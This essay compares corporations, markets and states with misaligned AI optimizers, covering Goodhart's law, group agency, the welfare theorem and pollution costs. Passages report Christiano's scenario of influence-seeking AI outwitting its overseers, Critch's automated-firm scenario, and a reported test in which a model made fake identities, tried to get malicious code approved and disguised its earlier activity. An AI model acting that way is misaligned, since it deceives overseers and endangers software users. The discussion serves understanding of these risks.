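# Corporations, markets and bureaucracies as existing misaligned optimizers

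## The comparison between institutions and artificial intelligence, and where it came from

Companies, markets and government agencies are human inventions that pursue goals on a scale no single person could manage. Since at least the 1950s, writers in computing, politics and science fiction have compared them with an artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues the wrong objective. In the simplest version of the comparison, people set up an institution and give it a measurable goal. By becoming very good at reaching that goal, the institution harms people whose interests the measure leaves out. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, worry that the same thing could happen with software.

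### The basic concepts

An optimizer is a system whose behavior reliably pushes some quantity up or down, whether or not it has a mind or a plan. A thermostat, for example, warms a cold room "with no knowledge of what it is doing or why", as the political theorist David Runciman (2023) writes in *The Handover*. The word suits institutions because we can ask whether a firm's conduct reliably raises its profit without first settling whether the firm wants anything.

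A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what people want. The newsletter Silicon Continent uses the familiar example of schools, where the aim is for pupils to learn and test scores are what officials can measure. Learning and scores often rise and fall together, but problems arise when rewards depend on the scores.

Goodhart's law describes that trouble. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted by the website Missing Chapters. A measure stops tracking what it stood for once people gain by moving it. *Proxy failure*, a set of lecture slides by von Gaudecker and Stenhammar, illustrates the law with Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Residents cut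 the tails off live rats, so the number of tails no longer showed how many rats had been killed.

The social scientist Donald Campbell added a second kind of damage. Under Campbell's law, which Sketchplanations sets out in *Campbell's law*, heavy reliance on an indicator corrupts the indicator and also tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". New York's police used a data system called CompStat to track crime and hold commanders to account. FlowingData's *The Crime Machine* (2018) relays a podcast's account of commanders who noticed that they also controlled the paperwork. Some refused to take reports from victims or threw reports away. The crime figures became less accurate, and the policing got worse. This is an anecdote, but the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse reaches a compatible result with a formal model of policing, in which monitoring by numbers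 can lead even officers who care about the public interest to concentrate on work that does not serve it.

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and better information. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Benjamin Kuipers (2012) gives the example of a company board facing a takeover. Shareholders may want the highest bid, but directors, who may lose their seats if the bid succeeds, can fight it off with a "poison pill", a device that makes the purchase ruinously expensive. Shareholders know less about the company than the directors do, so they can mistake a self-serving refusal for a prudent one.

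Finally, a system is misaligned when it pursues an objective that departs from the interests of the people it should serve or the people it affects. The term is vague unless one names those people, because a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river may serve its owners well and the town downstream badly. The inventor and computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2015) doubts that corporations serve even their owners well. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, he writes that no intelligent chief executive believes that their corporation efficiently benefits its shareholders.

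### From artificial man to slow AI

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of sovereign power, by comparing the state to a machine. If a watch moves itself by springs and wheels, he asked, why not say that it has an artificial life? He described the state as an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than the natural men who made it for their protection. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and the safety of the people is its business. The machine therefore has an explicit goal, and the failures Hobbes lists in this passage are sedition (its sickness) and civil war (its death). Both are breakdowns, and the worry that the machine might run smoothly toward a bad end came later.

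Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), expressed that later worry in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). He discussed a review of his earlier work by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had imagined a governing machine that would make the state the best-informed player in every human game. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He feared the people who might use it, and political leaders who might govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had designed them.

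Wiener also distinguished two ways a decision-making machine can fail its owner. A machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. A machine that can learn is like the genie in the bottle, because it need not decide as its owner would have. Wiener then applied both images to organizations. When people are used as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood, and he named bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as such machines. His account contains most of the modern comparison, though he held the humans who choose what to ask for responsible.

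Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that large corporations literally meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. They keep knowledge in databases and in their employees' heads, and they draw conclusions through business processes. They can also act against their most powerful members, as Apple did when it fired its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. A thermostat also meets the definition, however, so meeting it does not prove much. His more interesting point is that competition between corporations favors those that behave as if driven to survive, whereas a robot is designed and may have no such drive. Kuipers considered the risk of a robot takeover "very small". The bad future he described was one in which corporations subjugate humans as humans do dairy cows.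 He thought people could still avoid it by changing the laws that create corporations, if they retain the power to do so.

In his talk *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) questioned whether anyone retains that power. He described corporations and nation states as early intelligences, probably not conscious, whose "emergent" goals arise from the workings of the whole and match those of no founder, shareholder, employee or customer. His argument rests on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. Hillis reasoned that a huge company has more possible states than any one person, so no individual can control it. This conclusion is too strong, because the law counts only against complete control by one person. Many people can still exercise partial control through courts, elections and contracts. Hillis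 himself said in the discussion afterwards that humans can influence these goals and that the question is "a matter of power balance".

Hillis observed that employees could once decline to apply a company policy that was senseless or unkind, but as more of the policy moves into code, they cannot solve a customer's problem even when they are willing to. In his account, information technology gives institutions more power over their own members and lets firms hold together at sizes that would once have made them unmanageable.

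In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a keynote to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) bluntly called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He was responding to fears of a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only priority is to make paperclips and which converts everything within reach into them. Stross argued that companies already behave like this. One may set out to brew beer and another to sell life insurance, but both must bring in revenue or go under. He called this instrumental convergence, a term from AI safety for the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources, survival and freedom from interference. He added that when selling a product is not the easiest way to bring in revenue, companies try to change the rules instead.

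Parts of Stross's talk weaken its thesis. He grants that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximizer, have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. He also reports that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts fewer than 20, so if companies seek survival, most are not very good at achieving it.

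AI researchers have used the comparison in the other direction, treating the problems of existing institutions as a milder form of those AI could cause. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for has no quick score to learn from. Machine learning improves a program by trial against a score, so it makes the first kind of task much easier and helps less with the second. Institutions already favor what they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to push them further. Companies would deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until it became more profitable to manipulate consumers and capture regulators.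 For a while, he writes, this might look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

The second half of the essay describes a darker scenario, in which training might accidentally favor AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Once such systems outwit the people checking on them, humans could lose control altogether. The institutional vocabulary could mislead readers here. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that readers would picture a takeover without force, and Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of this second scenario. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

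Runciman, who had presented *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017) at a machine-learning symposium, returned to Hobbes in *The Handover*, which argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents that people built for their own convenience and that then transformed human life. He calls this change the "First Singularity", after the futurists' word for a moment when machines remake the human condition. Economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. The same agents also brought global wars and colonial exploitation, and they still have the means to end the world. Runciman considers them machine-like because people can copy them, with roughly the same design working in Denmark and South Korea. He does not count ancient Rome as a robot, though it was also powerful. Modern institutions are also more than a parallel to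 AI, because states and corporations paid for it and built it.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, rejects the distinction other writers drew between institutions and AI when comparing them. "Superintelligence is already all around us," he said in a November 2025 talk, giving corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples (*Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Harvard Gazette). He thinks engineers make digital systems dangerous when they separate them from people, because the systems then lose the human feedback that would keep them stable. This is advice about designing AI, and it is little help in judging whether the older superintelligences serve the people inside them. His use of "superintelligence" is also very broad, since it covers both religions and neural networks.

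### Warning, reassurance, redirection

These writers agree far more on the likeness than on what it implies. Some take it as a warning. Hillis expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so", meaning like organizations that have grown beyond their designers' intentions. This inference is modest and fairly strong. If capable systems made of people drift from their purposes without anyone intending it, builders of AI should expect the same difficulty. But the inference does not show how bad the result will be. The rat bounty in Hanoi wasted some money, so a forecast of catastrophe needs a further argument about what happens when the optimizer is much stronger.

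The same history can be reassuring. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, responding to Hillis's 2019 talk, pointed out that people on average became healthier as corporations and nation states arose, and that no principle forces corporate goals to conflict with human ones. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* goes much further, predicting that a world of corporations run by superintelligent machines "won't be that different for humans than it is now", except that people will be better supplied. Gopnik's point about averages is hard to dispute, but it applies to AI only if whatever made institutions tolerable is also present in AI. That is doubtful, because institutions have always needed people to carry out their orders, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has listed many other differences.

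A last group uses the comparison to redirect attention from hypothetical machines to the institutions themselves. Stross called Elon Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind", given the companies Musk runs, and the writer Ted Chiang has made a related charge about capitalism. Hillis asked why people do not first work out how to control corporations, since "we have a real example now". His version is more persuasive because it does not require AI risk to be imaginary, and whatever works on corporations might later work on machines. Kuipers and Stross relied on forecasts, made in 2012 and 2017, that human-like AI was remote or its dangers slight, and those forecasts have to be checked again. The harm corporations do also does not show that the risk from AI is small.

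Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and none can replace the others. Philosophical argument can clarify what it would take for a company to have goals of its own, but not how any company behaves. Economic theory identifies conditions under which the pursuit of profit serves buyers, but real markets only partly meet them. The best evidence of cause and effect usually comes from natural experiments, which study a change the researchers did not make, such as a takeover or a new rule, though the results may hold only for one industry or period. Lobbying records show what firms spend and sometimes what they gain, but they are weaker evidence of motives. Historical cases show how severe the harm became and how long people took to stop it, but scholars tend to choose cases because they went badly. Field experiments on regulation test whether a particular restraint changes what firms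 do. Researchers can observe AI directly in experiments where AI agents run firms, but the settings are much simpler than any real company.

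## Whether firms, markets and states are agents with goals

Calling a company an optimizer leaves open whether it has goals of its own. The answer affects what people can do about the harm it causes. If the company is an agent, they can blame it, punish it or try to change its goals. If it is only a process, there is nobody to blame, and they have to change the conditions it runs under.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a standard definition of an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to act on both when the world fails to match what it requires. A group agent is an organization that meets this definition in its own right, in a way that cannot be reduced to any one member. The definition does not require consciousness, and one of the book's examples is a simple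 robot. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, calls this a "mechanistic" view of agency and contrasts it with a "volitional" view, which applies the word only to beings that make decisions out of their own desires.

This definition is so loose that it nearly counts a thermostat as an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) helps narrow it by arguing that social scientists cannot make sense of what some organizations do without crediting them with beliefs and goals. He adds that when our best explanations require some property, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, which is how physicists justify believing in gravity. A thermostat fails this test because the bending of a metal strip in the heat explains everything it does. Pedestrians on a street also fail it as a group, and so do workers on strike, because we can explain the strike through the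 individual workers.

List thinks firms and states qualify as agents. Economists and scholars of international relations model them as rational actors, and he suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. This part of his argument is partly empirical, so its strength depends on how well those models have predicted what firms and states do.

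### How a group can hold a judgment that most of its members reject

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why a group's beliefs cannot always be just the majority view of its members. If they were, there would be little reason to credit the group with beliefs of its own. The paper uses a case devised by legal scholars, in which a three-judge court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the court must find the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges think as follows.

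| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority of the court accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes on the conclusion alone, it finds the defendant not liable. If it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, it finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges believe otherwise. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

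The gap is even wider in another of their examples, in which three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each condition passes by two votes to one. If the group decides by its votes on the conditions, it adopts a conclusion that none of its members holds.

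List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can remove the difficulty if it must work for every combination of rational individual opinions, count all members equally and treat all propositions alike. In the court, exactly two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there were not both a contract and a breach". A rule that meets these conditions depends only on the number of votes, so it must give all three statements the same verdict. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the court holds that there were both a contract and a breach while declining to accept either. The full theorem covers any group of two or more people.

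Groups therefore have to give something up. Many give up treating all propositions alike, deciding the premises first and letting them bind the conclusion. The pressure to do this grows over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it considers whether to cut other spending. If it wants its program to be consistent, it cannot simply take another majority vote. It has to stick to its earlier decisions or revise them, much as a person would.

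This is good evidence that an organization's judgments can differ from its members' judgments, and we don't need to assume a group mind to explain the difference. But the members' votes still determine the result, and members can manipulate the procedure. Judge 1 wants the defendant to go free and can bring that about by pretending to doubt the contract. A group has a consistent view of its own only while its procedures can withstand manipulation by its members.

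### Corporate decision structures and the likeness to AI

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts the philosopher Peter French's 1979 case for corporate agency. French held that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for making decisions, and that this structure turns the acts of individuals into an act of the company. He imagined three executives deciding whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. Each might have private reasons for his vote, but French said that if the vote to join followed the company's rules and fitted its established policy, Gulf Oil had joined for corporate reasons.

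The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the company carries out and shapes what those people intend. In later work, which Fourie also describes, he distinguished intentions that literally exist in a conscious mind from "as-if" intentions, which we ascribe to groups by analogy or for legal convenience. This objection matters when judging whether a company can deserve blame, but much less when predicting what it will do, because an as-if goal that reliably guides ten thousand employees has much the same effects as a real one.

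List applies the same reasoning to machines, suggesting that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, with "hardware" that is social rather than electronic. Both group agents and robots take in information from several sources and must combine it into something consistent enough to act on. But List also points out that a company consists of people and cannot act unless some of them do, whereas people usually design or operate an AI system without being part of it, and it may need little from them once it is running.

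List illustrates the practical side of the likeness with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no individual was held legally responsible in proportion to the disaster. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility, and that autonomous AI systems could create similar gaps.

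### Firms as bundles of contracts and as coalitions

Many economists would reject the question of what a firm wants. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, complained that economists treated the firm as a "black box" that maximizes profit, without a theory of how people with conflicting objectives produce that result. They defined the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus for contracts between individuals. They remarked that nobody speaks of the wheat market as a person with motives, and that it is a mistake to speak of a firm that way. *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition* traces how the two economists used their definition in public debates about corporate responsibility and regulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

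Gindis (2009) objects that such accounts either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to the sum of its parts. A firm may well consist of contracts, but this doesn't show that it has no goals, just as nobody concludes that a robot has no goal because it consists of wires and motors. Contracts can set up a board, a voting rule and a chain of command, which let a group form a judgment and act on it.

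Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how managers make decisions, posed a more damaging challenge. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). They saw the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who never fully settle their differences. An executive holds it together as a political broker, often by making promises about policy in return for support. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting, a promise that also changes what the school is trying to do.

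Cyert and March described companies that set acceptable levels for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and start searching for something better when they miss one. Such a firm does not maximize anything in particular. Departments also slant the information they send upward to sway decisions, and recipients learn to discount it. In List and Pettit's terms, this interferes with the firm's picture of the world as well as its goals. Gibbons, an economist at MIT, concludes that organizations can be both more and less rational than their members. That seems right, and it means a firm's agency is a matter of degree.

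### How close firms come to maximizing profit

If firms seek only profit, as in the textbook model, they should not leave large sums of money uncollected. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow tested this with sales records from American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains (*Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, 2019). Shoppers in some neighborhoods are much more sensitive to price than shoppers in others, so a profit-maximizing chain should charge different prices in different stores. They estimated from the records how strongly sales in each store responded to price, then calculated what the chain should have charged there.

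Most chains charged nearly the same prices in all their stores. The median chain gave up about $16 million of profit a year compared with the benchmark. But differences in average prices between chains broadly matched the benchmark. Each chain responded to its customers as a whole and ignored much of the variation between stores. People in the industry often attributed uniform pricing to managerial inertia and worries about the brand. If varying prices would annoy customers, the true loss may be smaller than $16 million, because the benchmark doesn't account for that reaction.

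For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment in which they offered free consulting to large textile firms near Mumbai. Plants chosen at random received months of help adopting standard practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. The comparison plants received only a short diagnosis. Productivity in the treated plants rose 17 percent in the first year.

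The practices were ordinary and publicly available, so a firm seeking profit should already have adopted them. Many owners had never heard of them or doubted that they would pay, and weak competition allowed badly run firms to survive. When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the others. Only 17 firms took part, all in one industry and region, so the 17 percent figure is a poor guide to firms elsewhere. Still, the random assignment makes it hard to argue that these firms were already maximizing profit.

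A firm with a functioning board, decent records and a chain of command therefore meets List and Pettit's definition fairly well, although a coalition in open conflict may stop meeting it for a while. The firm is also an optimizer, since its conduct generally pushes profit up, but it can stop far short of the maximum. Habit and ignorance played a large part in the shortfall in these two studies, and kindness does not explain it. Poor management may partly protect people whom the pursuit of profit would hurt, and better management could remove that protection. But poorer households might gain if the chains maximized profit more carefully, since by DellaVigna and Gentzkow's estimates, uniform pricing raises what they pay relative to richer households.

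### States as bargaining bureaucracies

Scholars who explain wars and crises often write as though "Moscow" or "Washington" were a single person making decisions. *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, examines this habit. Although the Soviet operation depended on secrecy, crews built their launch sites in Cuba without camouflage and in the same layout as at home, which helped American analysts recognize them from the air. The crews' standard routine explains this better than a plan by a single mind that wanted secrecy. In Washington, the CIA and the air force argued for days over whose pilots should fly over western Cuba, which delayed the discovery of the missiles.

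Allison also treated the American decision to blockade Cuba as the outcome of bargaining among the president's advisers, who saw different risks because they held different offices. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that this understates leaders' responsibility, because a president chooses the heads of departments and decides whom to listen to. His objection is reasonable for the top of the government, but it does not explain why the launch sites were left uncamouflaged, which served no leader's purpose.

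A state comes closest to being an agent when a small group reports to one leader on one urgent problem, and even then other organizations have to carry out the decision. Usually it looks more like many agents that share a legal name. A state is also harder to describe as an optimizer than a firm is, because it has no single measure comparable to profit. An individual agency with a numerical target is a better candidate. The New York police commanders who refused to take crime reports were lowering the recorded crime figures quite reliably, whatever the city or the country as a whole was trying to achieve.

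### Markets, which optimize without deciding

Buyers and sellers in a market have beliefs and goals, but no procedure, such as a board vote, combines these into a judgment on which the market then acts. By List and Pettit's definition, a market therefore should not count as an agent. Markets still respond to events in ways that look intelligent, and the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and users all over the world use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek thought no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge that goes into such a price. One could perhaps call the price a representation of scarcity, but it is much harder to find anything in the market that could count as a motivation,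 because the market does not prefer one price of tin to another.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that people should stop thinking of large AI models mainly as agents in the making. A price condenses what millions of people know about tin, and a government's statistics condense its citizens' lives into a few categories. In their view, a language model similarly condenses the enormous body of text that people have written. They therefore group it with markets and bureaucracies as a way of organizing and passing on what humans know. All of these summaries leave things out, and what they leave out affects who gains from them.

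This is a fairly good description of a trained model answering questions, but it is less convincing for systems that developers set to work on long tasks. Fourie cites a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about tests of Mythos 5, an unreleased model from the company Anthropic. In pursuit of its assigned goal, the model created several fake identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. That sequence is hard to explain without mentioning a goal, so by List's test the system has a better claim to agency than any market. So the same technology can apparently be a social summary in one use and an agent in another.

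Hayek's tin users produce a result that serves most of them. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, collects cases of the opposite kind. In one, a thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

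Then one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other owner would also gain $299 by switching off, however many have already done so. Once 400 have switched off, even the polluters earn only $600, less than they earned when everyone cooperated. The process continues until all thousand farms earn nothing, and it reliably lowers the water quality even though no owner wanted dirty water.

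Alexander thought that competition in general tends to work like this, sacrificing whatever does not help competitors win. He drew on the philosopher Nick Land, who treats capital itself as an intelligence. He also listed things that hold the process back, including spare resources, physical limits and people's ability to coordinate. These qualifications are important because the lake example shows what happens if nobody can make rules, and real fishing communities and governments often do make them.

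Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, called this sort of process a "robust agent-agnostic process" in a 2021 essay on how a world with many AI systems might go wrong. Such a process leads to much the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. If a more scrupulous owner replaced any one of those on the lake, the other 999 would still have the same incentives. In Critch's main scenario, companies automate their management one after another because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other and gradually use up resources that humans need to live, though no single system set out to harm anyone. The scenario is a story, so it cannot show how likely such an outcome is, but it does show that checking each AI system separately for bad goals could miss a danger that arises from how the systems compete.

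Markets are therefore not agents, but they can be powerful optimizers, and what they increase or reduce depends on the rules and prices that participants face. The lake's market has no goals, so no one can persuade it to care about clean water. But the owners or their government can raise the cost of polluting, and in Alexander's example a fine of $300 a month would be enough to keep every filter running.

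## When prices and consumer choice serve people, and when they do not

Hayek's tin users and Alexander's fish farmers all act in their own interest, but only the tin users face a price that reflects how their choices affect other people. Economists can say fairly precisely when prices reflect these effects well enough for self-interest to serve others, and they have measured some cases where prices do not.

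### The first welfare theorem

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the central result, the first welfare theorem, in separate papers in 1951. They showed that a competitive market in which everything people care about has a price reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no other use of the same resources could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

To put this in symbols, write xᵢ for the goods person i consumes, ωᵢ for the goods they own at the start and uᵢ for how highly they rank a bundle of goods. Write yⱼ for the production plan of firm j, counting what it makes as positive and what it uses up as negative, and p for the list of prices. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and choices in which:

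- each firm's plan yⱼ earns the highest profit, p·yⱼ, of all the plans it could carry out;
- each person's bundle xᵢ is the one they rank highest among those they can afford, with an income that comes from what they own and their share of profits;
- supply equals demand, so Σxᵢ = Σωᵢ + Σyⱼ.

The theorem is that no feasible alternative xᵢ′ gives everyone uᵢ(xᵢ′) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ) and at least one person strictly more.

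Suppose such an alternative existed, with bundles xᵢ′ and production plans yⱼ′. Anyone who gains from it would receive a bundle they could not afford, since otherwise they would have bought it. Everyone else would receive a bundle that costs at least their whole income, provided people can always find something more to want. Adding up over everyone gives p·Σxᵢ′ > p·Σωᵢ + p·Σyⱼ. But the alternative must come from the same starting goods plus what firms produce, so p·Σxᵢ′ = p·Σωᵢ + p·Σyⱼ′. Firms would then earn more total profit under the alternative than under the plans they chose, which is impossible because they chose the most profitable ones.

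Profit can be a good proxy objective because, at the right prices, a firm that pursues only profit also chooses the plan that gets the most value out of the available resources.

The assumptions are demanding. No buyer or seller can be large enough to move prices. Buyers have to know what they are getting and choose what is best by their own standards. There can be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone outside a transaction and are not included in its price. In the symbols above, uᵢ depends only on person i's own goods, so it leaves out any harm from a neighbor's smoke.

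Even when all of this holds, the outcome may be unfair. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping anyone else would make the owner worse off. The theorem also doesn't imply that people's wants are worth satisfying, since uᵢ records what someone prefers and a preference for cigarettes counts like any other. An economy that nearly meets the conditions may not be nearly efficient. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition fails, coming closer to meeting the others can do harm. For example, breaking up a polluting monopoly may lower prices and so increase sales and pollution.

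### A polluting factory and a scarce medicine

Imagine a factory that makes 1,000 cans of paint a month at $40 each and sells them for $50. Customers could buy the same paint elsewhere for $50, so they would lose nothing if the factory closed. The factory's fumes cause $15 of illness per can among people who live nearby. A filter would cost $6 per can and cut the damage to $3. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax such producers by the amount of damage they cause.

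| Per month | No tax, no filter | Tax, no filter | Tax and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Production cost | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Filter | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Tax | $0 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Factory's profit | $10,000 | −$5,000 | $1,000 |
| Damage to neighbors | $15,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Profit plus tax minus damage | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | $1,000 |

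Without the tax, the factory earns $10,000 while leaving people as a whole $5,000 worse off. A $6,000 filter would save the neighbors $12,000, but the factory has no reason to buy it because the savings go to someone else. With the tax, the filter turns a loss into a small profit, so the factory has a reason to buy it even though its goal hasn't changed. If no filter existed, the tax would make the factory close, which would also be an improvement.

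A pollution tax works only if someone measures the damage properly. A tax on visible smoke would encourage a factory to switch to an invisible poison, an example of Goodhart's law. The polluter may also know more about the damage than the officials who set the tax, as DuPont did about a chemical it released in West Virginia.

Markets can also fail people when prices are correct. Suppose two people want the only dose of a medicine. Ben will be ill for twenty weeks without it, and Anna will be ill for one. Anna is rich and would pay up to $2,000. Ben would pay everything he has, which is $300. Anna outbids him and gets the dose for slightly more than $300. She would pay up to $2,000 per week of illness avoided and he would pay $15, so a week of her health counts about 133 times as much as a week of his.

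This outcome is Pareto efficient, because Ben cannot offer Anna enough to give up the dose. If public insurance gave Ben another $2,000, he could outbid her, and that outcome would be efficient too. Who recovers sooner depends on how much money each had at the start. A good argument for letting the price rise is that it encourages companies to make more of the medicine, but the extra doses would not reach Ben this week.

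### How large the missing costs are

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated what air pollution from each American industry cost other people in 2002. In a model of the country's air, they added one ton of a pollutant at one source and recalculated the nationwide damage, including deaths, illness and lost crops. The increase in damage was the cost of that ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at each of 10,000 sources and multiplied the results by actual emissions, which gave a total of $184 billion a year.

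They then compared the damage with each industry's value added, which is what its output sells for minus what it buys from other industries. Value added includes wages and rent as well as profit, so this test is harder to fail than the one the paint factory failed. Damage clearly exceeded value added in seven industries. The ratio of damage to value added was 6.7 for burning solid waste, 5.1 for oil-fired power, 4.7 for sewage treatment and 2.2 for coal-fired power. In all manufacturing, damage was only about 1 percent of value added.

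Coal plants did the most damage, at $53 billion a year, and early deaths accounted for 94 percent of it. Muller and colleagues estimated that including carbon dioxide brought the damage to 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour of coal power. Households paid an average of 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity at the time, much less than the full cost of coal power once this damage was counted.

The figures depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. The main estimate uses $6 million and counts the deaths of older people for less, because they lose fewer years. With $2 million, the ratio for coal falls to 0.8, and with $6 million for people of every age, it rises to 5.6. Whether coal power destroyed more value than it added is therefore open to dispute. But the ranking of industries hardly changes, so the finding that coal power was among the worst polluters for its size is quite secure.

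A high ratio also does not mean that an industry should close. Sewage plants protect public health, and their fees are probably lower than the value of that protection. The study concludes that many of these industries pollute too much. Putting a price on pollution can leave most of the problem in place if the price is too low. Coal plants, for example, already traded permits to emit sulfur dioxide, but for most plants the permits cost less than the damage. The study estimates that a tighter limit would have raised the plants' costs slightly and cut the damage by about $30 billion a year.

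The gap can shrink a great deal, though. Muller estimates in *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy* that air-pollution damage fell from roughly 30 percent of American output after the Second World War to under 10 percent in 2016. Regulation is a likely cause, since Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, but the trend alone doesn't show how much of the decline came from regulation rather than from new technology or a changing economy.

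The missing cost is also large for greenhouse gases. In *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023) covered about 15,000 public companies worldwide. They multiplied each company's direct emissions by $190 a ton, a US government estimate of the harm each additional ton does to society, and divided the result by the company's operating profit. The average was about 44 percent. At $51 a ton, the Obama administration's figure, it would be roughly 12 percent.

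The average does not describe a typical company well. The University of Mannheim (2023) reported a median of only 3.6 percent, and four industries (utilities, materials, energy and transportation) accounted for 89 percent of the damage. The differences within industries are more surprising. According to a later summary of the research, *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* (2025), damage among diesel railways ranged from 14.7 percent of profit at the cleaner end to 31 percent at the dirtier end. If every company above its industry's median came down to the median, direct emissions would fall by 70 percent. This assumes that dirtier firms could copy cleaner ones, which may be impossible where they make different things. Most of the emissions figures are also outside estimates, because most companies do not report their own.

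These numbers measure damage, but Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer point out that they cannot be used to divide responsibility for it between a company and its customers. Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, gave the Associated Press (2023) the example of his own move from New York to Boston. The moving company's emissions count against the company, but those Romer produced by driving some books himself do not. If the company had been put out of business, he would just have driven everything himself.

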